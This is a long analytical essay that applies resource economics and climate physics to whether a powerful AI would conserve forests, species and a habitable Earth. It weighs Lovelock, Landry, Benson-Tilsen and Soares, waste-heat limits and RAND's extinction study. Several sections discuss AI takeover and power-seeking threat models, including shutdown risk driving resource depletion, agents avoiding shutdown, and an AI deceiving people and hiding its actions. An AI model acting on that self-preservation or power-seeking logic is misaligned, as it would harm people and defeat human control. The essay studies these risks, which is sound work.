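The risk of shutdown is easier to put into the formula. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that multiplies the value of each later period by a discount factor γ and has a probability p of being shut down in each period, so its effective discount factor is γ(1 − p). If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, a steady income of 1 a period is worth about 50, compared with 100 if there were no risk of shutdown. If a period is a year, the discount rate δ rises from about 1 to about 2 per cent, and the owner keeps the forest at 30 per cent of capacity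 instead of 40. If p is 10 per cent, δ is about 12 per cent and the owner fells the whole forest. Even a system with no impatience (γ = 1) would fell everything if it expected a yearly risk of shutdown of about 5 per cent or more.

This applies only if the resource would stop serving the system's goals after shutdown. A system that expects its successor to share those goals can leave the forest for it to use.

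People who might lose their property behave in much the same way, though not with every resource. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Deacon and Bohn, 2000) compared countries with more and less secure ownership. According to a summary by Godoy et al. (2001), political uncertainty speeds up forest clearing but slows the extraction of oil, gas and minerals, because drilling and mining need a lot of money before they produce anything. An AI that expected people to replace it soon would likewise have reason to take what it could get quickly, but little reason to invest in a mine.

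More patient AI systems would be better for forests but could be harder to control. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) analysed a simplified agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training. The higher the agent's discount factor, meaning the more weight it gives to future rewards, the larger the share of such goals that would lead it to avoid shutdown. In Saklakov's model, an agent that has removed the threat of shutdown discounts the future less, so it would have more reason to conserve after taking control than before.

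### Goals that end, and goals that do not need the system

A system whose goal has an end point may eventually stop needing its environment. Bostrom's sand-counting system, for example, has no use for the island or its own power supply once it has finished counting. But such a system may still have reason to conserve until near the end. If the owner's goal ends in 30 years and δ is 1 per cent, the best plan is to hold the forest at 40 per cent of capacity for almost the whole time, then fell all of it at the end. Until that final felling begins, nobody could tell this owner from one who meant to keep the trees for ever. If the machines can fell only a tenth of K a year, the felling begins between four and five years before the deadline.

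The best current models handle simple deadlines correctly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the question set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, and the leading models chose it 95 to 100 per cent of the time. A small model that the researchers studied in detail chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late. A capable system with a deadline would therefore probably recognise that a forest has no value to its goal after the deadline.

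Other goals don't require the system to exist. If it wants a disease cured and doesn't mind who cures it, it can count benefits that arrive after its shutdown. The risk of shutdown then no longer affects δ, which makes conserving more attractive. But such a system also doesn't need to keep running, contrary to the second premise of the dependence argument, so it would use up the last of its fuel if that served the goal better.

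Speed can matter more than either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours in order to test its drugs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) described this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, which rejected it on moral grounds. One conversation is weak evidence of how a capable agent would act, but Thorstad's wider argument doesn't depend on it. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. The owner in Colin Clark's model cares only about the proceeds, whereas a system with several values might leave a forest standing even when felling it would be more profitable. Anyone who predicts that such a system would fell the forest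 has to show that its other values are weak.

### An industry that doubles every year

The return on other investments could become the largest of the three parts of δ. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He found that output could double about once a year, because the economy could build its own workers and reinvest most of what it made. Allowing for construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years, or closer to two without fossil fuels. *The industrial explosion*, a post, also estimates that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year.

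An industry that doubles every year returns 100 per cent a year, and one that doubles every two years returns 41 per cent. A forest that grows at 5 per cent a year takes about 14 years to double, and an industry doubling every year would grow about 16,000-fold in that time. Clark's formula implies that even a perfectly patient owner would turn the forest into factories if it could.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for building things to last. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, covers why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and must be replaced after ten years. At a δ of 100 per cent, the replacement costs only about 0.1 in today's terms, so paying much more now for a longer-lasting bridge would be foolish. An owner would have as little reason to pay for the upkeep of soil or water that it will not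 need for another decade.

All this assumes growth that no economy has achieved. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) objected that his analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little idea of how likely it is.

There is also a problem with applying Clark's formula to such an economy, because it assumes a constant price. If factories make machines ever more cheaply while the supply of timber stays the same, a tonne of timber may buy more machines every year. With a price that rises by a share π a year, the owner gains from both growth and the price:

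r(1 − 2x/K) + π = δ

When δ is 100 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the price has to rise by more than 95 per cent a year for the owner to keep any trees. That could happen if demand for timber doubled along with everything else and timber had no substitute. If factories can make a substitute, the price will stay low and the owner will cut down the forest.

### When nothing else will do

How much the lack of a substitute matters depends on whether the system can get by with less. Suppose it can, but each time it halves its use of a resource, one more tonne becomes twice as valuable to it. This rising value slows the loss, and the system never uses up the last tonne. But if δ is greater than r, the stock still shrinks, eventually by about δ − r a year. If δ is 6 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the stock halves about every 70 years. If δ is 20 per cent instead, it halves in less than five years.

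The dependence argument is most convincing if the system cannot run at all below some minimum level of the resource, because the system would then lose all its future income if it used the resource up. If it earns 1 a year, that future income is worth 1/δ, or 50 at a δ of 2 per cent, so the gain from using up the resource would have to exceed 50 years' income. The high return on factories is no longer a reason to use it up, because the factories would stop too. The only remaining reasons are impatience and the risk of shutdown.

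The case for conserving a resource holds only until a substitute is ready. If the system needs 1,000 tonnes a year and expects a substitute in eight years, it has to keep enough to supply 8,000 tonnes and can use the rest freely. If the date is uncertain, it has reason to keep more. The date is considerably uncertain for human labour, since Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are far apart.

A resource can also survive because its owner does not want much of it. A forest with a capacity of 1,000,000 tonnes and an r of 5 per cent grows by at least 8,000 tonnes a year while its stock is between 20 and 80 per cent of capacity. An owner who has a use for only 8,000 tonnes a year would not run down a stock in that range, even with no thought for the future. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found more generally that when the benefits are not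 proportional to the harvest, a discount rate above the growth rate makes extinction the best policy only if the stock starts small.

But limited demand would not protect the forest for long if the industry doubled every year. Use of 100 tonnes a year would pass 8,000 in less than seven years. Patience may not protect a species that has already become rare, either. Many populations die out if they fall below a certain size, and Cropper found in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that using up a small enough stock of such a population can be the best choice whatever the discount rate.

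### The value of waiting to find out

So far we have assumed that the owner knows what the resource is worth. If it doesn't know, and can't undo the loss, it has a reason to wait before using the resource up. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed this idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are indifferent to risk.

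Suppose that clearing a habitat brings in 10 now. A year of research would reveal whether it is worth 40 standing, which has a probability of 20 per cent, or nothing. Its average value standing is 8, so a planner who looks only at averages will clear it. But an owner who waits can keep the habitat if it turns out to be valuable and otherwise still clear it for 10. Waiting is therefore worth

(0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10)/(1 + δ) = 16/(1 + δ)

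This is more than 10 unless δ exceeds 60 per cent. More generally, if clearing brings in C and there is a probability q that the habitat is worth a larger amount V, waiting is better as long as

δ < q(V − C)/C

The option value of keeping the choice open is the value of choosing after the news minus the value of choosing now based on averages. In the example it is 16 − 10 = 6, measured in next year's terms. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it can never be negative, whether or not the owner is cautious, because an owner who learns something can always stick with the original plan. This shows only that information is useful, and an owner may still lose more from the delay than the information is worth.

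The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this value: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the owner can learn more by waiting. If no discovery could make the habitat worth more than 10, waiting gains nothing. The argument also doesn't always favour restraint when an owner can choose how much to clear. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument for restraint holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail, for instance when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one year to another.

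Under certain conditions, option value has the same effect as a lower discount rate, according to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992). Option value may not offset very fast growth, however. In the example, waiting is worth 11.3 to an owner whose factories double every two years. It is worth only 8 to an owner whose factories double every year, so that owner clears the habitat at once.

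However, a very capable system might do the research in a week instead of a year. The owner would then lose little by waiting, even with factories that doubled annually, and waiting would be worth almost 16. Greater intelligence can therefore reduce the loss from being careful. But the research would still find nothing of value four times out of five, and the owner would then clear the habitat a week later than planned.

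### Would samples or records be enough?

One thing a habitat might turn out to contain is useful information. Living things carry the results of millions of years of evolution in their genes, and some people argue that even a superintelligent system would want to keep such a store, because it could not easily recreate it. Fisher's 1987 paper makes a similar case for human owners. In Clark's formula, the information adds a yearly return v to each tonne left standing:

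r(1 − 2x/K) + v = δ

If r and δ are both 5 per cent, a v of 2 per cent is enough to make the owner keep 20 per cent of capacity instead of none.

Fisher argues that a large stock of each species contains more useful information than a few survivors would, because much of that information lies in the differences between populations and between individuals. Wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to a disease called rust within about five years, and breeders need wild varieties to restore it. A then recently discovered wild relative of maize grows back every year, and if breeders could transfer this trait to the crop, farmers could do much less ploughing and sowing.

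It is harder to answer the suggestion that the owner could store seeds and tissue, record the genomes, and then clear the land. How good would the records have to be? In the habitat example, suppose that recording costs nothing and preserves a share f of whatever the habitat would have been worth standing. Clearing now with a record is then worth

10 + 0.2 × 40f/(1 + δ)

At a discount rate (δ) of 5 per cent, recording the habitat and then using it up beats waiting if the record preserves more than about 69 per cent of the habitat's value (f). At 41 per cent, the rate for an industry that doubles every two years, preserving a quarter of the value would be enough. Good records therefore weaken the case for keeping the habitat, and the faster the industry grows, the less of the value they need to preserve.

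However, nobody can sample a species they have not found, and Fisher notes that tropical forests contain many undiscovered species. A stored genome also omits how the organism interacts with others, and it doesn't change, while living populations keep evolving defences against new diseases. Records don't help at all if the habitat is valuable for something it does, such as holding back floodwater.

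How much this information would matter to an AI depends on what the AI would use it for. Fisher's examples are about feeding people, so a system that ran no farms would lose nothing when wheat lost its resistance to rust. But it might learn a lot from living cells if it were trying to build the partly biological machines that Cotra describes.

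## Compare what machines need with what living things need

Even a patient system that conserves everything it needs will protect living things only if it needs them or the same conditions they do. James Lovelock believed that machines would need both. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that electronic beings far more intelligent than people would come to dominate the Earth, and that self-interest would lead them to look after its plants, animals and people. He called these beings cyborgs, though he meant that they would be made entirely of engineered materials.

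### Lovelock's argument

Lovelock was already famous for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things, rocks, air and oceans form a system that regulates itself and keeps the Earth fit for life. *Novacene* extends this idea to machines. The extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019) contains the main steps:

1. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, so overheating threatens anything that lives on Earth.
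2. Electronic life could not survive on an Earth much hotter than about 50°C, which is also roughly the limit for organic life.
3. The machines will therefore have to keep the planet well below that temperature.
4. Plants on land and in the sea already cool the planet by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
5. So the machines will preserve living things, and will want people as partners in the work.

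Lovelock accepted that electronics could in theory stand perhaps 200°C, but he thought that above 50°C a planet with this much water becomes so corrosive that nothing can last. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract, he puts the limit at 47°C. He meant the average temperature of the Earth's surface, now about 15°C, not the local temperature on a hot day. If the surface of the oceans warmed into the 40s, more water would evaporate, the vapour would trap more heat, and the planet would end up like Venus.

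Climate models give this some support. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) cites several that put the start of a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet can lose much of its water, at an average temperature of about 57°C, give or take 10 degrees. Lovelock's 47°C is at the bottom of that range.

A single temperature limit for organic life is harder to defend, because species tolerate very different amounts of heat. The National Research Council's *The Limits of Organic Life in Planetary Systems* (2007) reports microbes that grow at up to 121°C. A paper discussed in Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) puts the limit for land plants at about 65°C, based on a grass that grows in volcanically heated ground with the help of a fungus. People and most animals would be in trouble at much lower temperatures. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that 12°C of warming,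 which would bring the global average to 27°C, could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals. A machine that kept the planet just cool enough for itself could therefore leave it too hot for people, even if some microbes survived.

The argument is even weaker when extended from plants to people, because plants and plankton remove carbon dioxide and people mostly add it. In a BBC Science Focus interview, James Lovelock said that people would contribute intelligence. But he also expected the machines to think about 10,000 times faster than people, so it is hard to see what human intelligence would add. At best, the argument gives machines a reason to keep forests and plankton.

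### Could machines cool the planet some other way?

Lovelock himself said in the same interview that his cyborgs could put up mirrors to reduce the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that such projects would be well within their ability. Mirrors would substitute for the cooling that living things provide.

Blocking a small share of sunlight would offset the Sun's gradual brightening. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* reports the book's claim that the Sun gives out 20 per cent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago. That averages about half a per cent every 100 million years, so a shade that blocked half a per cent of the sunlight would cancel 100 million years of brightening. A system would also have little reason to preserve forests now to prevent a problem so far away. At an effective discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a loss 1,000 years from now counts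 for about one twenty-thousandth of the same loss today.

Lovelock's more urgent worry was that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the living things that remove carbon dioxide and let the planet overheat comparatively quickly. This risk gives machines a better reason to keep the biosphere healthy. Forests also repair and replace themselves without any work from the machines, while a shade made of mirrors needs maintenance. If the shade failed, the heat it had been blocking would arrive at once. A careful system might therefore keep living things as a backup even after it had built its mirrors, if they were worth the land they occupied.

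A reviewer for UnHerd asked why machines as powerful as Lovelock suggests would keep the Earth recognisable at all, when they could remove the inconveniently warm atmosphere or turn the whole planet into memory banks and processors. The reviewer also complained that Lovelock's book has no references, so readers cannot check why he thought otherwise.

Lovelock did not think the arrangement would last. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that the machines would need the organic world "initially at least". The extract on Peter Fisk's site describes oxygen as a nuisance to them and water as far too plentiful for their comfort. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, describes what might follow: solar-powered "plants" that generate electricity, trees that bear batteries instead of fruit, and a brown sky with little oxygen.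 Lovelock thought organic life would probably die out eventually, and he didn't expect the machines to grieve. The best-known argument that machines will protect the living planet therefore supports only temporary protection.

### Landry's argument that machines need a hostile planet

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks that machines and living things need such different surroundings that they cannot share a planet for long. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as any machine that can expand itself and has no limits on what it can decide. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of his work for general readers, starts with chemistry. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500°C, and silicon compounds such as quartz between 500 and 3,000°C. Making silicon hardware therefore takes far more heat than living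 things can stand. Living things also need oxygen and water, which rust machines.

Landry concludes that machines and living things could coexist only with a barrier between them. Machines would have to maintain the barrier, because people could not build anything strong enough to stop them. It would also have to stay perfect forever, since a single hole could let through machines that multiplied until they had consumed every living thing.

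According to the summary, machines would do this work only in return for something. It divides everything people can offer in trade into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would be better than people at physical and mental work, and would have no use for human reproduction. They would therefore have nothing to gain from the barrier and would let it lapse.

The chemistry doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Silicon melts at about 1,414°C, and factories already melt it to grow crystals for chips while people work in the same building. The furnace wall is enough to protect them, and a crack in it would not end life on Earth. Hardware also spends very little time in a furnace. Chips run more efficiently in the cold, a point conceded in a footnote to the summary. The real danger depends on how far machines and their factories grow, because they could spread until they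 left no room for anything else.

A commenter called Linda found a different weakness. In her view, the claim that people have nothing to offer only restates the familiar problem that an AI will not care about people unless its designers make it care. To prove that safe AGI is impossible, Landry would have to show that nobody can make an AI care about people. He replied that two kinds of being can share aims in the long run only to the extent that they get and use energy in the same way. This seems too strong, because people get their energy very differently from plants, and Lovelock pointed out that Londoners still go to Kew Gardens to look at them. Landry could answer that people and plants at least need the same air and water, which machines do not need.

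### What heat, oxygen and water do to machines

Lovelock and Landry both treat oxygen and water as bad for machines. That is half true, as this rough comparison shows:

| Condition | Most plants and animals | Machines in use | Factories that make chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Need moderate temperatures | Work best when cool, but can run in hot air with more cooling | Use furnaces at over 1,000°C, indoors |
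| Oxygen | Need it to breathe | Corrode faster with it, but engines and gas-fired power stations cannot burn fuel without it | Use it to grow thin insulating layers on silicon |
| Water | Need it to live | Suffer from damp, but often use water for cooling | Use large amounts of very pure water to rinse wafers |
| Sunlight | Need it directly or through their food | Can use it for power | Can use it for power |

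Metal corrodes much faster in damp air than in dry air, and salt makes it worse. Engineers can prevent this by coating the metal or sealing delicate equipment in a box of dry nitrogen. Changing the air in a box takes far less effort than changing the atmosphere, so corrosion alone gives a system little reason to dry out the planet or remove its oxygen.

Oxygen would not run out quickly by accident. Burning every living thing on Earth would use up only a small fraction of 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air. If machines replaced all the plants, animals would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen.

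Temperature matters more, because a chip can lose heat to the air around it only if it is hotter than that air. The rate at which a given cooler removes heat is roughly

H = (T_chip − T_air)/R

where R measures how strongly the cooler resists the flow of heat. Suppose the chip must stay below 90°C. In air at 20°C the difference is 70 degrees, and at 50°C it is 40. The same cooler then removes 57 per cent as much heat, so the system has to slow the chip down or fit a cooler about 1.75 times as effective. Computing gets more expensive as the air warms, but it does not suddenly stop at 50°C.

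Power stations lose less from hotter surroundings. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_H and releases heat at T_C has a maximum efficiency of 1 − T_C/T_H, with both temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). For steam at 800 kelvins, this limit is 64 per cent when the surroundings are at 15°C and 59 per cent at 57°C.

So machines have some reason to prefer a cool planet, as Lovelock said, and some reason to prefer a dry one with less oxygen, as Landry said. Neither preference is strong while machines can change the conditions inside a building instead.

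### Could the planet change without anyone planning it?

A later version of Landry's argument is the theory of substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material a system runs on. *Substrate Needs Convergence* defines it as the theory that AGI will gradually change under evolutionary pressure to expand, until it makes the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. This version does not rely on what machines prefer.

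Remmelt, in *the convergent dynamic we missed*, explains how this might happen. A self-sufficient AI system would constantly have to replace its vast population of parts, from lines of code to mines. Some parts would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that helped similar parts last or multiply, and those parts would become more common whether or not the system had chosen them. Over time, the surroundings would come to suit hardware, which can tolerate many conditions that people cannot. Remmelt compares this to a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat the rats and the parasite can continue its life cycle.

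Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Remmelt argues that it would be much faster than biological evolution because machines could reuse functions that people had already built, copy code exactly, and make new parts in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up.

A simple calculation makes the speed less surprising. Suppose one part in a million has a side effect that makes its numbers grow 1 per cent faster than those of the others, and that factories make a new generation every month. After about 1,390 generations, or 116 years, half of all the parts will have it. But now suppose that inspectors find and remove a share c of these parts in each generation. With an advantage of s, the parts spread only if

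(1 + s)(1 − c) > 1

When s is 1 per cent, removing 2 per cent of them each month is enough to make them die out.

The dispute is therefore about how well a system could inspect itself. A critic replied to Remmelt that an AI could use error-correcting codes and have many copies of itself check one another, so almost no corruption would survive. It could also move to a different kind of hardware, or keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. Remmelt answered that such codes catch a flipped bit but not the combined effects of thousands of factories. Inspection would also leave in place the parts whose harmful effects it could not detect.

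That last point is a good one and applies to any safety check, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible in principle. An effect strong enough to kill most living things would change the air, the water or the temperature, and a system could measure all of these even if it couldn't trace the cause to a particular part. Remmelt grants that a system can control temperature and pressure, but says that innumerable subtler conditions matter too. Nobody has shown that these would escape notice until it was too late, and the figure of 500 years is only an estimate. The theory does identify a way that damage could build up even if the system means no harm. How serious this is depends on how carefully the system watches for the damage and whether it cares about it.

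### Taking from a region the system does not care about

Machines that could operate beside forests might still have reason to take the land under them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that all of an agent's best plans take useful resources from a region it doesn't care about, provided the resources gained make up for those used to take them. This result covers such machines because it doesn't depend on the conditions the agent needs.

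Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns more resources than it uses a "cheap lunch". Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return more. The agent must be able to start the plan with resources that it isn't using elsewhere, and the gains must arrive in time to be useful. If the extra resources would not improve the agent's results, the theorem proves only that at least one of the best plans takes them, and another may leave the region alone.

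They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns that place into an X, or it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent cares about a region with four 0s but not about the neighboring region, which also has four places. Using only the first region, it has to burn two of the 0s to convert the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns everything in the neighboring region instead, it can convert all four 0s.

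An agent that cares about the neighbouring region may still destroy what is there. If it gives some weight to 1s in that region, it will turn the 0s into 1s or burn them for energy, leaving at most one 0 unchanged. Anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern would still lose it. Similarly, a system that valued living matter by its mass might replace a rainforest with tanks of algae. To protect an ecosystem, it would have to value roughly what is already there.

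The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows the consequences of its actions and always finds the best plan, whereas real systems rely on approximations. The agent judges only the final state of the world, so it doesn't matter how long the plan takes or what happens on the way. More resources can never make the agent worse off, and its actions in one region affect the others only through the resources it gains or uses.

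The last two assumptions fail for energy on a real planet. A factory warms its neighbours' air as well as its own, and past a certain point more energy can leave everyone worse off, including the factory's owner.

### How much heat can the Earth take?

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, however clean its source. More efficient chips can do more work with each unit of energy, but that unit still turns into heat. Balbi and Lingam worked out what this waste heat would do to a planet whose energy use keeps growing. They start from the balance between the heat that the surface gains and the heat that it loses:

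(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing by 4 spreads it over the whole globe, including the side in darkness. A is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Q is the waste heat per square metre, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. On the right, σ is a physical constant, and τ accounts for the greenhouse effect, which stops some of the surface's heat from escaping.

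Without waste heat, the left side comes to 340 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre, and T is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. If nothing else changes, the waste heat that would raise the temperature to T is

Q = 238 × [(T/288)⁴ − 1]

Q is now only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. For 6°C of warming, T is 294 and Q is about 20. That is some 500 times today's waste heat, or nine doublings. The formula gives these results for four levels of warming:

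| Warming | Why it matters | Q (watts per square metre) | Doublings from today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Might be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 9.0 | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12°C | Large areas could be too hot for placental mammals | 42 | 10.0 | 350 years | 10 years |
| 32°C | Lovelock's limit of 47°C for machines | 125 | 11.6 | 405 years | Under 12 years |
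| 42°C | The planet could start to lose its water | 172 | 12.1 | 425 years | 12 years |

The 6°C figure comes from computer models in which the loss of some species leads to the loss of others that depend on them, and it assumes rapid warming. Lovelock was less worried, and thought the Earth could probably withstand a rise of 5 or even 10 degrees, as long as no asteroid impact or eruption happened at the same time.

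If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, close to the average since about 1800, people and machines would have three centuries to respond. If an automated industry doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, they would have nine years, assuming that the world's total energy use doubled with it. An industry that began with 1 per cent of the world's energy use would need almost seven more years to reach the same point, and longer if each machine came to use less energy.

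Heat therefore gives machines a reason to stop growing at some point, which supports Lovelock. But even if his limit for machines is right, they would reach it at six times the energy use that causes 6°C of warming. At 2 per cent growth a year, the industry could keep growing for 90 years after passing the point at which biodiversity might collapse. Lovelock also suggested that an average temperature of 30°C might set off unstoppable further heating. A system that took this into account would stop sooner, but still at about two and a half times the energy use that causes 6°C of warming.

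Moderate warming would hardly deter the system. In the earlier example of a chip at 90°C, air 6 degrees warmer makes the cooler about 9 per cent less effective. By the time the air had warmed that much, the system would have 500 times as much energy.

### How far to trust the numbers

The formula treats the planet as a single point with one temperature. It leaves out heat carried by air and assumes that clouds, ice and water vapour stay constant, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. They tested it against a climate simulation of the United States and western Europe with 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, and the simulation gave between 0.44 and 0.54°C.

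Such errors have much less effect on the number of doublings. If each watt caused twice as much warming, all the thresholds would come about one doubling earlier. If engineers found a way to cut waste heat to a tenth, the thresholds would come a little over three doublings later. Three doublings take more than a century at 2 per cent annual growth, but three years in an industry that doubles every year.

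The assumption of endless exponential growth is much weaker. Balbi and Lingam mention a study that imagined ten possible futures for Earth's technology 1,000 years from now, and energy use had stopped growing in five of them. Growth might also cause a collapse that ends it.

### Solar panels, shades and factories in space

Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone uses it, so solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or burning fuel. It still adds some, because dark panels absorb light that the ground and clouds would have reflected. If P is the energy that the panels take in and A_s is the share of light that they reflect, the added heat is

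Q = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

For perfectly black panels this is 0.3 × P. If real panels convert a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, each unit of electricity comes with 1.5 units of added heat, which is still less than a nuclear power station releases for the same output.

Black panels covering all of the Earth, oceans included, would add 102 watts per square metre and warm it by about 27°C. That is less than the 32°C of warming that Lovelock thought machines could stand, so an industry that ran entirely on sunlight falling on the Earth might never reach his limit, even if it left no light for plants. Warming of 6°C would require panels over a fifth of the planet, an area equal to about two-thirds of all the land, and living things would lose their habitats to the panels long before that.

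The system could also offset its waste heat with a shade in space. The shade would have to block about 9 per cent of the sunlight to cancel 20 watts per square metre, and 72 per cent to cancel 172. The Earth would stay at 15°C, which would suit the machines, but at the higher level plants would get little more than a quarter of the light they get now. A shade would not allow much more growth after that, because it would have to block all the sunlight once waste heat reached 238 watts per square metre, about 38 per cent more.

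Another way to lose heat would be to get rid of the greenhouse effect, as the UnHerd reviewer half-suggested. At 15°C the ground gives off about 390 watts per square metre, but the atmosphere lets the planet lose only 238 of them. If all 390 watts escaped and the Earth reflected as much sunlight as before, machines could release another 152 watts per square metre without any warming. But most of the greenhouse effect comes from water vapour and carbon dioxide, and removing them to cool machines would kill living things, which cannot do without them.

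Moving industry into space avoids these conflicts, because factories there can release their heat without warming the Earth. Balbi and Lingam consider it one of the few ways for a civilisation to keep growing without ruining its planet. They also suggest moving energy-intensive work to lifeless worlds. But most of the industry would have to move. Moving half of it would delay the warming by only the time the industry takes to double in size, which is one year if it doubles annually, while moving 99 per cent would delay it by between six and seven doublings.

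The move into space would also have to come early enough. At 2 per cent growth, there would be centuries to develop the rockets and factories, but if industry doubled every year, the machines would have to put nearly all their new industry in space within a decade, or pause growth until they could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that richer supplies of energy elsewhere would not be enough to protect the Earth, because a system that could take those might take the Earth's as well.

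## Weigh the power to do harm against the cost of restraint

The power argument is strongest if intelligence alone lets a system do whatever it likes to its surroundings. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) tests an extreme version of this idea by examining whether an AI could kill every human being.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

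Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, since even a catastrophic war would leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

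The third route was deliberate heating of the planet, which the researchers concluded could cause human extinction. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for a very long time. Enough of them would leave people no refuge, whereas under ordinary global warming people could move towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, which quotes the study at length, reports that the researchers were unsure what an AI would contribute to such a plan.

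To cause extinction by any of these routes, an AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for the three routes his team studied, but an industry could also overheat the planet with waste heat just by continuing to grow. Killing every last human is also much harder than damaging the biosphere. RAND would not count a war that left 800,000 survivors as extinction, but such a war could ruin farmland and forests across whole continents.

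The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI would have no deadline, could use any method, and would no longer need to hide. It would not need to aim at extinction either. If machines kept taking over farmland and the human population fell by 1 per cent a year as a result, it would go from eight billion to zero in about 2,300 years. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative, and it does not establish that an AI could take control.

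Control might also pass to AI without a struggle. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how people could come to choose only among options that AI had shaped for them, with no clear moment at which they lost control. They might even feel relieved, because decisions would seem to be getting easier.

More intelligence increases some kinds of power more than others. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that extra thinking helps a great deal with well-defined problems such as chess, but much less with weather, markets or ecosystems, because thinking cannot supply missing data. If he is right, a system might be able to destroy an ecosystem long before it could predict one or build a replacement. That would weaken the power argument's claim that the system could find substitutes for its environment, but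 not the claim that it could do harm.

### When is it rational to seek power?

A system that can do harm still needs a reason to do it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith gives the usual reason, that power almost by definition helps achieve objectives.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) replies that power can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible would keep you waiting if it stopped to gather resources first.

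Some people answer that acquiring power would have little downside for a superintelligent system. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires. The objection is good when the downside is effort or lost time, but weaker when it is the chance of failure, since greater ability can reduce that chance whatever the agent wants.

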